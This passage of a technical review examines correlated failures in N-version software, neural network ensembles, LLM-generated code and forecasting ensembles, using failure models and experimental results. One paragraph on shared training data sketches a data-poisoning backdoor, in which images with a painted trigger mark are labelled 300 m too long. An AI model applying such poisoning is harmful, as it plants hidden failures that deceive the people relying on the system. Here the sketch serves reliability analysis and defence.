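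*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that apparently different logical errors still caused correlated failures. It concluded that some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a later NASA experiment with programs for an inertial measurement unit. Two versions had different faults in the module that identifies broken sensors. Both tended to fail when a sensor's status changed, which caused bursts of joint failures although the faults had little else in common. Showing that two models work in different ways therefore doesn't show that they fail on different inputs.

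### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected to the experiment. As Knight and Leveson quote them, they argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They criticized the program's small size, the 200-case acceptance test and the lack of required programming standards. They also cited a flight-control experiment at UCLA, in which developers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and found only one pair of identical faults among them.

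Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiment did not test independence, because it counted identical faults and did not report how often versions failed on the same input. This is a good answer, because identical faults and joint failures differed so much in their own data. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in so much detail that the programs had nearly the same design.

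They defended the quality of the programs by pointing out that those in an earlier UCLA experiment had an average failure rate of 27%, although they conceded that the UCLA test cases may have been harder. Their participants were not all beginners, and one with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program written by a student with none.

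Their best evidence probably came from a NASA experiment run by other researchers, including Kelly. Teams at four universities wrote 20 versions using a method close to the one used at UCLA. The researchers ran the versions on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently.

Joseph also objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. They counted every input on which a majority of versions failed, but he argued that a system gives a wrong result only if a majority make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. The appropriate definition depends on whether the system can safely stop. The similarity of errors also matters for regression, because the median can still be accurate when two estimates fail in opposite directions.

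The critics were at least partly right about the development process. Bishop reports eight similar faults in the Knight and Leveson programs and only two in each of two later flight-control experiments that followed the stricter process, though with fewer versions. The more recent of the two had about 0.05 remaining faults per thousand lines of code, compared with around 3 for Knight and Leveson. A better process can therefore make shared faults rarer, but none of this work showed that the remaining failures are independent. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their program, not that N-version programming never works.

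### Eckhardt and Lee's explanation

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that versions developed in perfect isolation can still fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. This can happen whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Developers could write a large population of programs from one specification. For a program drawn at random from this population, let V(x) be 1 if it fails on input x and 0 otherwise. The difficulty function θ(x) is the average of V(x) over such draws, which is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on x.

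Now draw two programs independently. On any one fixed input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the draws are unrelated, so

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

The system receives many different inputs, so the next step is to average over the inputs in the proportions in which they occur in use. Writing E for this average and Var for the variance across inputs,

P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var(θ(x))

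The term (E[θ(x)])², the square of the average failure probability, is the probability that both programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so two programs from the same process fail together at least that often. They fail together exactly that often only if θ is the same on all inputs, except for a set that has probability zero in use.

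The derivation also shows why isolating the developers does not stop their versions from failing on the same inputs. Their failures are independent for any given input, but not across all inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails, the input is more likely to be hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

For example, suppose θ is 0.0001 on 99% of inputs and 0.1 on the remaining 1%. The average failure probability is then about 0.0011. The table gives the number of failures per million inputs, calculated both from the model and by assuming independence.

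| Event | With these hard inputs | If failures were independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 1,099 | 1,099 | 1 |
| Two versions both fail | 100 | 1.2 | 83 |
| At least two of three versions fail | 280 | 3.6 | 77 |
| Three versions all fail | 10 | 0.0013 | 7,500 |

About 91% of a version's failures occur on the hard inputs, so once one version has failed, another has about a 9% chance of failing on the same input, compared with 0.11% on an arbitrary input. The failure correlation between two versions is only 0.09, but because failures are so rare, joint failure is 83 times as common as it would be if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem, because the probability of joint failure varies with the input.

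Versions fail independently only if θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is the same for every input. If θ were 0.6 everywhere, the versions would be useless, but their failures would be independent. On inputs where θ exceeds one half, majority voting makes failure more likely. At θ = 0.6, one version fails 60% of the time and a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and adding more versions moves the failure rate closer to 100%. If θ is that high on 1 input in 1,000, no number of versions from the same process can bring the system's failure rate much below 1 in 1,000.

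The model gives the average over all pairs that a process might produce, but a real system contains one particular pair, which could by luck have no joint failures. Chen and May (2014) emphasize this limitation in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution* and add that nobody can build the whole population of programs to measure θ. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual because its parameters are hard to estimate.

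### Why some inputs are harder

Some inputs are hard because people tend to misunderstand them, but a program's structure can also make inputs hard. Bishop calls one such mechanism error masking. For example, an output may be true if any of several conditions is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, the output is still correct whenever another condition is true. The error becomes visible only when all the other conditions are false, which happens with probability P₀.

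Suppose two programs calculate a condition that affects their outputs only in situations that occur with probability P₀. They calculate it wrongly with probabilities a and b, and these errors are independent of each other and of the situation. Their outputs are then wrong with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀. Both are wrong together with probability abP₀, because the same situation exposes both errors. If the output failures were independent, this probability would be only aP₀ × bP₀, which means joint failures are 1/P₀ times as common as they would be under independence. If P₀ is 1%, they are 100 times as common, even though the programmers' errors were unrelated.

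The anti-missile program contains many operations of this kind, so Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case. Programs that mainly do arithmetic leave less room for masking, which is somewhat encouraging for regression. But the programs in the NASA experiment were largely arithmetic, and joint failures still limited the gains from redundancy.

### Two processes with different hard inputs

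Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to versions that come from different development processes. Process A has its own difficulty function θ_A, and process B has θ_B. The same reasoning gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(x) θ_B(x)] = E[θ_A(x)] × E[θ_B(x)] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

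Suppose that, in the earlier example, two processes each have a failure probability of 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0.0001 on the rest, but their hard inputs don't overlap. Two versions, one from each process, then both fail on about 0.2 inputs per million. This rate is nearly six times lower than if the versions failed independently, and almost 500 times lower than for two versions from the same process.

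But this advantage is easily lost. If half of process A's hard inputs are also hard for process B, the pair fails together on about 50 inputs per million, 41 times the rate expected if they failed independently. In this example, the covariance is negative only if less than 1% of one process's hard inputs are also hard for the other. Using a different programming language or another team is unlikely to make the overlap that small when the difficulty lies in the problem itself. The designer needs two processes that share almost no hard inputs, and evidence of this from failures that are rare and hard to observe.

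A weaker benefit is much easier to obtain. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative,

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²])

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average for two unmixed pairs, one from each process. If the processes are about equally reliable, mixing them cannot hurt and usually helps, but if one is better, a mixed pair can be worse than two versions from that process.

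Negative dependence occurs in practice. Bishop describes measurements on three nuclear reactor shutdown programs in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. Some pairs of faults caused joint failures far more often than independence implies, and others far less often. In the strongly negative cases, a fault in one program could only change an output wrongly to 1 and a fault in the other only to 0, so the two were never wrong together. Similarly, two regression models would never fail together if only overestimates were dangerous and one of the models always erred on the low side.

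### Why imperfect diversity can still pay

Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated, though less than designers hoped. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, a majority vote of three versions failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000 on average, compared with 70 in 100,000 for a single version, a reduction by a factor of roughly 18. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 1 input in a million, a reduction by a factor of over 600.

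Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions can be worth having despite such correlations. The size of the benefit varies widely and is sometimes uncertain even for a single experiment. For the NASA programs, Knight and Leveson list failure rates of 0.006 for single versions and 0.0002 for triples, a reduction by a factor of 30, while Bishop reports an unbiased estimate of only 4. For one of the later flight-control experiments, Bishop gives a factor of about 13. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that diversity increases reliability but no agreement on how much.

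Bishop also gives an argument that does not rely on independence. If a version has no faults with probability p, at least two of three versions are fault-free with probability p²(3 − 2p), and these two can outvote the third whatever it does. At p = 0.5, three versions offer no advantage over one. At p = 0.9 their risk is about a third of a single version's, and at p = 0.99 about a thirtieth. Diversity would then help most when the versions are already very good, so it cannot replace careful development.

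This argument is of little use for learned regression models. A small program may well contain no faults, but a network that estimates distance from images will almost certainly have errors larger than the tolerance on some inputs. The benefit of using several networks therefore depends almost entirely on whether they fail on the same inputs.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have made separate versions easy to produce, and researchers have begun to repeat the old experiments with them. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the anti-missile specification to coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing and running programs. They used 23 models, spread across five agent systems, and asked each model for a version in each of three programming languages, which made 69 attempts. Of the resulting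 programs, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test, and 27 of these never failed on a million random inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Using different languages or agent systems often did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was again geometric. The task requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Ron and colleagues attribute many joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Here the specification seems clear, but the agents still made the same mistake.

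Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups had no failures. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but their totals suggest a more modest conclusion. The totals are almost exactly what we would see if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on another 10. On the 419 inputs, θ would be 18/48, so a single program would fail about 38% of the time and a majority of three would still fail 31% of the time.

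Most of the measured gain comes from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures, and voting would reduce this only to between 120 and 140. Voting therefore works well against a single poor version but does little about a mistake that over a third of the versions share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After discarding solutions that failed basic tests, they counted how many tests both solutions in each pair failed. If two solutions fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and their failures are unrelated, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more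 failures than this, and on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 71.8% did.

This baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so the excess includes the effect of varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Separating ordinary tests from edge cases removes only part of that effect. The figures are good evidence that failures coincide, but they do not measure how often two models made the same mistake. To find that out, Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty solutions by hand. For one problem, 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault.

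Voting slightly raised the average proportion of solutions that passed every test, from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups of either size achieved a little under half of the improvement expected if their members had failed independently. When all members came from the same language model, that share fell to about a quarter. Changing the programming language mattered less than changing the model, and changing the prompt hardly mattered.

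No combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and the stronger models in their study shared fewer failures with other models, so newer models might do better. But different solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

### The difficulty function for regression

Eckhardt and Lee's argument does not depend on programs or programmers. It needs only a random process that produces versions and a clear definition of failure. For regression, the process is a training run with random starting weights and random batches, and the event is a tolerance failure. If f is the model that a random training run produces, y is the true value and τ is the tolerance,

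θ(x) = P(|f(x) − y| > τ)

For a fixed input x, θ(x) is the probability that a training run produces a network that fails on x. Two networks trained separately by the same procedure are independent draws, so they fail together on a random input with probability E[θ(x)²], just as two independently written programs do.

In the runway example, with its 30 m tolerance and 10 m of scatter, θ is 0.27% on ordinary inputs and 69% on inputs where every network tends to overestimate by 35 m. Suppose 1% of inputs, perhaps images with heavy glare, cause this overestimate. A single network then fails on about 1 input in 100. Two networks would both fail on about 1 input in 11,000 if their failures were independent, but they actually both fail on about 1 in 210.

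The networks in this example share a bias, so their signed errors are also correlated. But failures can coincide even when the error correlation is zero. Suppose instead that the networks have no bias on any input, but the scatter is 30 m on the difficult 1% of inputs. Two networks' errors on those inputs are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so they are uncorrelated. Yet each network exceeds the tolerance on 32% of these inputs, and two networks fail together about 30 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A designer who measures only the error correlation would not detect this.

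Averaging helps here, though it would not help with a shared bias. The average of three networks, each with 30 m of scatter, exceeds the tolerance on only 8% of the difficult inputs.

Littlewood and Miller's extension also applies if two training procedures replace the two programming methods. Changing only the random seed leaves θ unchanged, because the new network comes from the same procedure. Changing the architecture may change θ, but a useful second procedure must do well on the inputs where the first does badly. This is hard if both procedures use the same training data, because a condition missing from the data can be difficult for every architecture.

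## Shared training data as a common cause of failure

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same data set, because collecting a second is expensive and giving each member less data makes it less accurate. A flaw in that data set can cause all the members to make errors on the same inputs, even if they have different architectures or starting weights.

### How a flaw in the data reaches every member

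The simplest flaw in shared training data is a gap in the inputs it covers. Suppose the load on a wing part rises steadily with airspeed over the speeds in the training data, but climbs much faster above them. ReLU networks tend to extrapolate in straight lines, so all the networks in an ensemble would underestimate the load at higher speeds, though their predictions may disagree somewhat because their slopes differ a little.

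A data set can also contain a pattern that holds there only by accident. Suppose the worn bearings in an airline's maintenance records all came from engines on short routes. A network can then predict a bearing's remaining life from signs of short flights, and it probably will if those signs are easier to learn than the faint vibration of a worn bearing. Every ensemble member that learns this shortcut will dangerously overestimate the life of a worn bearing on a long-haul aircraft.

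Developers often adapt a pretrained network, one already trained on a large general data set, to their task with fewer examples. If every ensemble member uses the same network with its early layers fixed, all of them work from the same internal description of each image. When those layers produce nearly the same description for a snow-covered runway and a bank of cloud, no later layer can tell the two apart, even if developers adapt each member on separate data.

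Ensemble members also share preprocessing, which includes shrinking camera images, correcting lens distortion and matching each image with a record of the aircraft's position. If the software matches each image with the position 0.3 seconds later, an aircraft approaching at 70 m/s has flown another 21 m, so every distance in the training data is 21 m too short. Some of this software also runs in operation, where a fault changes the input to every member.

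An attacker can also poison the training data by adding or altering examples. For instance, the attacker might add images that show a small painted mark beside the runway, each with a recorded distance that is 300 m too long. Networks that learn this association would overestimate the distance whenever the mark appeared, but would pass tests on images without it. Bagging gives little protection, because if the attacker adds 200 such images, each member's random sample still contains about 126 of them.

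### An offset in the recorded answers

The distances in the training data come from a reference instrument, such as a laser rangefinder, which may be miscalibrated. Suppose the true distance for an input x is 100x m. The developer has three training examples, at x = 1, 2 and 3, and the recorded distances contain random errors of +3, −3 and +3 m. Each of the ensemble's three members fits a straight line through a different pair of examples and predicts the distance at x = 2.5, where the true distance is 250 m. The table compares their predictions when the instrument is calibrated correctly and when it adds 25 m to every reading.

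| Member | Training examples | Prediction, accurate instrument | Prediction, 25 m offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1 and 2 | 244 m | 269 m |
| 2 | x = 2 and 3 | 250 m | 275 m |
| 3 | x = 1 and 3 | 253 m | 278 m |
| Average | | 249 m | 274 m |

Adding 25 m to every training answer raises every member's prediction by exactly 25 m, so the average also rises by 25 m and the members disagree by the same amounts as before. This happens with any ordinary least-squares model that has a constant term, not only straight lines, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers, with weights that add up to one. Neural networks should behave almost the same way.

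Random errors in the recorded answers are much less dangerous than a constant offset because they partly cancel during training. Across 10,000 similar examples, independent random errors with a standard deviation of 25 m would shift the average answer by about 0.25 m, while a constant offset of 25 m would shift it by 25 m.

Testing doesn't reveal the offset if the test data come from the same instrument. In the runway example with independent errors and a 30 m tolerance, tests would show the average of three networks failing on about 0.2 inputs per million. If all recorded distances are 25 m too long, the average actually fails on about 19% of inputs.

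### The cost of sharing a data set

The difficulty model gives a formula for how much sharing training data raises the probability of joint failure. Let θ_D(x) be the probability that a network trained on data set D has a tolerance failure on input x, when only the starting weights and the random batches vary. The average of θ_D(x) over all the data sets the developer might have collected is the difficulty function θ(x).

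Two networks that share D fail independently for a fixed x and a fixed D, so they both fail with probability θ_D(x)². Averaging this over data sets gives

E_D[θ_D(x)²] = θ(x)² + Var_D(θ_D(x))

Two networks with separately drawn data sets both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The difference is Var_D(θ_D(x)), the variance of the failure probability from one data set to another. Averaging over inputs as well gives

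P(both fail, shared data) = (E_x[θ(x)])² + Var_x(θ(x)) + E_x[Var_D(θ_D(x))]

The first two terms are Eckhardt and Lee's formula, and they remain even if every network has its own data set. The last term, E_x[Var_D(θ_D(x))], is the increase in the probability of joint failure when the networks share a data set. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar problem, in which developers debug several versions of a program with the same tests.

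Suppose 1% of inputs show a snow-covered runway, and half of the data sets that the developer might collect contain enough snow images to learn from. A network fails on 2% of snowy inputs if its data set has enough snow images and on 80% if it does not. On all other inputs, it fails 1 time in 10,000.

| Event | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One network fails | 4,200 |
| Both fail, shared data | 3,200 |
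| Both fail, separately drawn data | 1,700 |
| Both fail, if failures were independent | 18 |

In this example, separate data sets nearly halve the joint failures but leave them about 95 times as common as they would be if the networks failed independently. Separate data sets help only because some contain snow and others do not. If thick fog hides the runway, every network fails whatever its data set contains, so the variance is zero and separate data sets do not help. They also do not help with snow if the developer collects images only in summer.

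### Separate data compared with more data

The formula compares two data sets with one set the size of either, but a developer who has two sets can also combine them and train both networks on everything. Keeping them separate is a poor defense against gaps in the data. In the snow example, the combined set lacks snow only if both original sets do, which happens a quarter of the time. With the combined set, both networks fail on 16.0% of snowy inputs, compared with 16.8% if each has its own set. Combining the sets helps a single network much more, reducing its failures from 41% of snowy inputs to 21.5%.

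Training each network on a separate data set is a better defense against wrong answers in the data than training both on the combined data. Suppose two equally large sets come from different rangefinders, one accurate and one that reads 60 m too long. Networks trained on separate sets would disagree by about 60 m, and a comparator could detect this. If the developer combined the sets, both networks would learn an offset of about 30 m, the average of the two, and would agree with each other.

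### Measured failure correlations with shared and separate data

The clearest experiments on separate training data are in image classification. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten letters from EMNIST. They varied whether the two networks shared training data, architecture and weight initialization method. For separate data, they split the training set into two halves with no images in common.

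The table gives averages over ten runs. The rate at which both networks fail, which the paper does not report, follows from its averages as p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the failure rate of one network and ρ here is the failure correlation.

| Shared by the two networks | EMNIST failure correlation | EMNIST accuracy | EMNIST, both fail | CIFAR-10 failure correlation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10, both fail |
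|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, architecture and weight method | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Data only | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 23% |
| Architecture and weight method | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |
| Nothing | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference, but the changes were small. One network had two convolutional layers and the other had three, and the two methods of drawing starting weights were close variants of each other.

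Training the networks on separate data clearly reduced the correlation between their failures, but it also made them less accurate. On EMNIST, networks with separate data failed together almost exactly as often as networks with shared data. On CIFAR-10, the networks with separate data failed together more often. A lower failure correlation therefore does not by itself show that joint failures are rarer.

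The loss of accuracy is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues state that they trained every network on only half of the data to keep the comparison fair. Two networks that share a half should then be no more accurate than two trained on different halves. The networks with shared data may have had more data. If so, the table shows the choice a developer faces between splitting a data set across two networks and giving all of it to both.

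Gottschalk and colleagues also tested whether differences in image difficulty explain the correlation. They divided the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If difficulty explains the correlation, failures should be almost independent within a group of equally hard images. But for EMNIST networks that shared nothing, the correlation was 0.27 in the most uncertain group and at least 0.98 in the four most confident ones. Confidence is only a rough measure of difficulty, and the confident groups presumably contained few failures. Those failures are still especially worrying for safety because the networks' uncertainty does not reveal them.

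### Training networks to fail independently

To reduce the correlation further, Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty to the loss. When one network gives a wrong answer, the penalty grows with the probability that the other network assigns to the same answer. At a moderate strength, this reduced the correlation on EMNIST to about 0.5. The share of images on which at least one network was right rose by almost 1 percentage point, from about 93.5%. (The paper also describes this figure as the accuracy of the pair's combined answer, but the failure rates in the table above match the first description.) At the greatest strength, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

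With five networks, a strong penalty reduced the average correlation to 0.43, largely by making some of them much less accurate. Individual accuracies ranged from 39% to 91%, and a majority of the five was right on only 64% of images, compared with 92% after ordinary training. Unequal failure rates alone lower the correlation. If one network fails on 9% of images and another on 61%, their failure correlation cannot exceed about 0.25, even if the worse network fails on every image where the better one does. A training method that aims for low correlation can therefore achieve it without making the ensemble safer.

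Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation between their failures much more than the penalty did. 3D-MNIST represents handwritten digits as points in space, and Gottschalk and colleagues gave each of five networks a flat view of the digits from a different angle. The average failure correlation was about 0.25, compared with 0.67 for five ordinary networks on EMNIST. Each network failed on about 25% of images because a single view loses information, whereas the EMNIST networks failed on about 9%. But all five failed together on about 3% of images, slightly less than the 4% on EMNIST.

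The two tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. If the networks had failed independently, all five would have failed together far less often, on about 0.1% of images. Some digits are probably so badly written that they are hard to read from any angle. Five views of one object are also less diverse than a camera, a radar and a lidar, which can fail for different physical reasons.

### A split-data test on handwritten digits

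A smaller test gives some evidence for splitting the data. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, split the 60,000 MNIST training images of handwritten digits in half and trained the same small convolutional network on each half. They repeated this for three versions of the network that differed in numerical precision. The individual networks classified between 99.30% and 99.56% of test images correctly. Adding the outputs of each pair raised this to between 99.50% and 99.57%, almost the accuracy of one network trained on all the images.

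Doran and Reif consider this promising, but sharing the data worked at least as well in their other tests. When they combined two networks of different precision, both trained on all 60,000 images, accuracy was between 99.63% and 99.66%. The difference is only about ten images out of 10,000.

They did not report how often the two halves of a split pair failed together, but they did report how often networks with the same training data gave the same wrong answer. One convolutional network failed on 0.42% of images and another on 0.49%, and both gave the same wrong answer on 0.21%, about 100 times the rate of joint failure expected if their failures were independent. A fully connected network, which has a very different design, gave the same wrong answer as the first convolutional network on 0.19% of images. In both pairs, the second network repeated about half of the first one's mistakes,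 so even a large change of architecture did little to reduce shared failures.

### Ensembles trained on faulty data

Faults in shared data don't always produce shared errors. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (2021), Chan, Narayanan and colleagues damaged image data sets by mislabelling random images, repeating images or removing them. They trained seven architectures on the same damaged data and took a majority vote. The table compares the vote's accuracy with the best single network's.

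| Damage to the training data | CIFAR-10, vote | CIFAR-10, best network | Traffic signs, vote | Traffic signs, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| 30% repeated | 86.9% | 84.6% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| 30% removed | 82.0% | 79.4% | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| 30% mislabeled | 79.9% | 72.7% | 91.6% | 89.0% |

On clean data, the best network was more accurate than the ensemble's vote. With 30% of the labels wrong, the vote was better by 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 3 on traffic signs. This advantage disappeared when 80% of the labels were wrong.

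Voting works here because random mislabeling contains no consistent pattern for the networks to learn, so they tend to make different mistakes. In one example, Chan and colleagues mislabeled half of the traffic signs, and four of the seven networks then misread a 70 km/h speed limit. Each mistook it for a different sign, so a system could at least have detected the disagreement.

Consistent mislabeling would be more harmful than random mislabeling. If annotators labeled 60% of cats as dogs, "dog" would be the most common label for pictures of cats, and every network that learned the data well would repeat the mistake. In regression, random mislabeling corresponds to noise that averages out, while consistent mislabeling corresponds to an instrument that reads too long in some conditions, such as rain.

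Real labeling errors seem closer to the consistent kind. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2025), in *D-semble*, collected published estimates of faults in real data sets, including 20% for a set of chest X-rays and 33% and 70% for two self-driving data sets. They then used an automatic tool to find probable labeling errors in five data sets. In four, the errors were concentrated in particular categories; the fifth had only two categories. In CIFAR-10, for example, the tool identified 385 cats labeled "dog" but only 27 labeled "truck".

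The 2025 study therefore added wrong labels in these realistic patterns. It compared ensembles with different architectures, bagged ensembles and snapshot ensembles, each with three members. The ensembles with different architectures usually did best, with exceptions especially on chest X-rays and when half of the labels were wrong. The comparison favored them, because Chan and colleagues chose the best of 35 ensembles with different architectures but the best of only seven ensembles of each other kind.

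Diversity was useful for choosing an ensemble when the training data might get worse. Across the ensembles for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, diversity measured with 10% of the training labels wrong explained 74% of the variation in accuracy with 50% wrong, while accuracy measured at 10% explained only 39%. The study excluded deliberate poisoning, so these results do not show that a diverse ensemble resists an attacker who mislabels examples in a consistent way.

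### Shared errors among large language models

Large language models come from many developers, but they probably share much of their training data because developers draw on the same public text. Comparing them is therefore a large-scale test of whether models built by separate teams make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second comparison of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

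When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they had the same developer or base architecture. Two models from Meta, one apparently built on the other's family, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, as one would expect if they shared a pretrained network. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9%, although neither developer has announced any connection between them. More accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture.

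A second study found the same trend with a different measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 85%, κ is about 0.57. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

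Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. On two sets of reasoning questions, κ rose strongly with accuracy. They calculated expected agreement as if all questions were equally hard, so varying difficulty could raise κ. However, they found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. They did not establish the cause, so shared training data are a plausible but unproven explanation. Both studies predate the current generation of models.

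These results concern how similar more capable models' answers are when they fail together, not how often they fail together. They are therefore consistent with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that the stronger models in their programming tests shared fewer failures with other models. Suppose two weak models each fail on 40% of questions, fail together on 24% and give the same wrong answer on 12%. Two stronger models might each fail on 10%, fail together on 5% and give the same wrong answer on 4%. The stronger pair would give the same wrong answer less often, but comparing their answers would miss 40% of each model's failures, compared with 30% for the weaker pair.

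Kim and colleagues included one task with numerical outputs, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. They defined a model's error as its rating minus a human's, and the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because any error in the human rating enters every model's measured error. If the models' own errors were independent and varied as much as the human's, the measured correlation would still be 0.5. A test that compares several regression models with one noisy reference instrument has the same problem.

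## How correlated errors are in regression ensembles in use

In some fields, many models predict the same number and the true value later becomes known. Comparing the predictions with the true values shows how correlated the models' errors are outside controlled experiments on shared data. Some of the best evidence comes from epidemic and weather forecasts, and from the reward models used to train language models.

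### Forecasts of COVID-19

During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from dozens of teams into one ensemble. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) compare the ensemble's accuracy with what it could have achieved if the models' errors had been independent. They define relative error as a model's mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the latest observation, so a value of 0.9 means 10% less error than the naive forecast.

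Between April 2020 and November 2021, 28 models contributed to the ensemble's forecasts of deaths. The ensemble's relative error was 0.66, which was 24% smaller than the median model's (0.87) but only about 1% smaller than the best model's (0.67). The ensemble is still useful because nobody knew in advance which model would be best. A similar ensemble for influenza ranked second in 2021 and fifth out of 17 in 2022.

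To show how much independence could help, Dudley and Eisenberg imagine 28 much weaker models, each with a relative error of 0.95. If the errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, averaging divides their variance by 28. Dudley and Eisenberg divide the relative error by 28, which gives about 0.03, a 97% improvement on the naive forecast. This appears to be a mistake, because mean absolute error scales with the standard deviation. The divisor should be √28, or about 5.3, which gives a relative error of about 0.18. Even 0.18 is probably unattainable, since no combination of models can predict unforeseeable events. But 0.18 is far enough below 0.66 that their main point still holds.

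A moderately high correlation between the models' errors, about 0.56, would explain the observed figure. At that correlation, the formula for equally correlated errors gives a relative error of 0.66 for the average of 28 unbiased models with a relative error of 0.87.

A constant bias shared by every model could produce the same result without any correlation. If the relative errors are treated as root mean squares, and every model had the same constant bias of 0.65 with the rest of its error independent, the average would again have a relative error of 0.66. Dudley and Eisenberg accept that most of the models were probably somewhat biased, but they do not separate the effect of bias from that of correlation. Their measured correlations cannot separate them either, because calculating a correlation subtracts each model's average error, and with it any constant bias. A shared bias would raise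 the correlations only if it varied, for example between growing and shrinking outbreaks.

### A few families of epidemic models

Dudley and Eisenberg measured how correlated models' errors were in forecasts of weekly cases from July 2020 to December 2022. The average correlation between two models was about 0.60, and many pairs exceeded 0.95. When they sorted the models into three groups by similarity, the average correlation within a group was 0.82, and with four groups it was 0.91. Correlations between groups were much weaker and sometimes negative.

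Sorting models by similarity produces groups with high internal correlations, so the figures of 0.82 and 0.91 partly reflect the method. However, the clustering persisted in a larger sample of 58 models sorted into 20 groups, where one group contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. The correlations are also only loosely comparable with the ensemble's accuracy, because they are for forecasts of cases and the relative error of 0.66 is for forecasts of deaths.

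The teams worked separately, but most relied on the same counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Only a few added other data, such as mobility, wastewater or internet searches. The teams also drew on a small number of methods, mainly simulations of how infection spreads, statistical time-series models, and machine learning.

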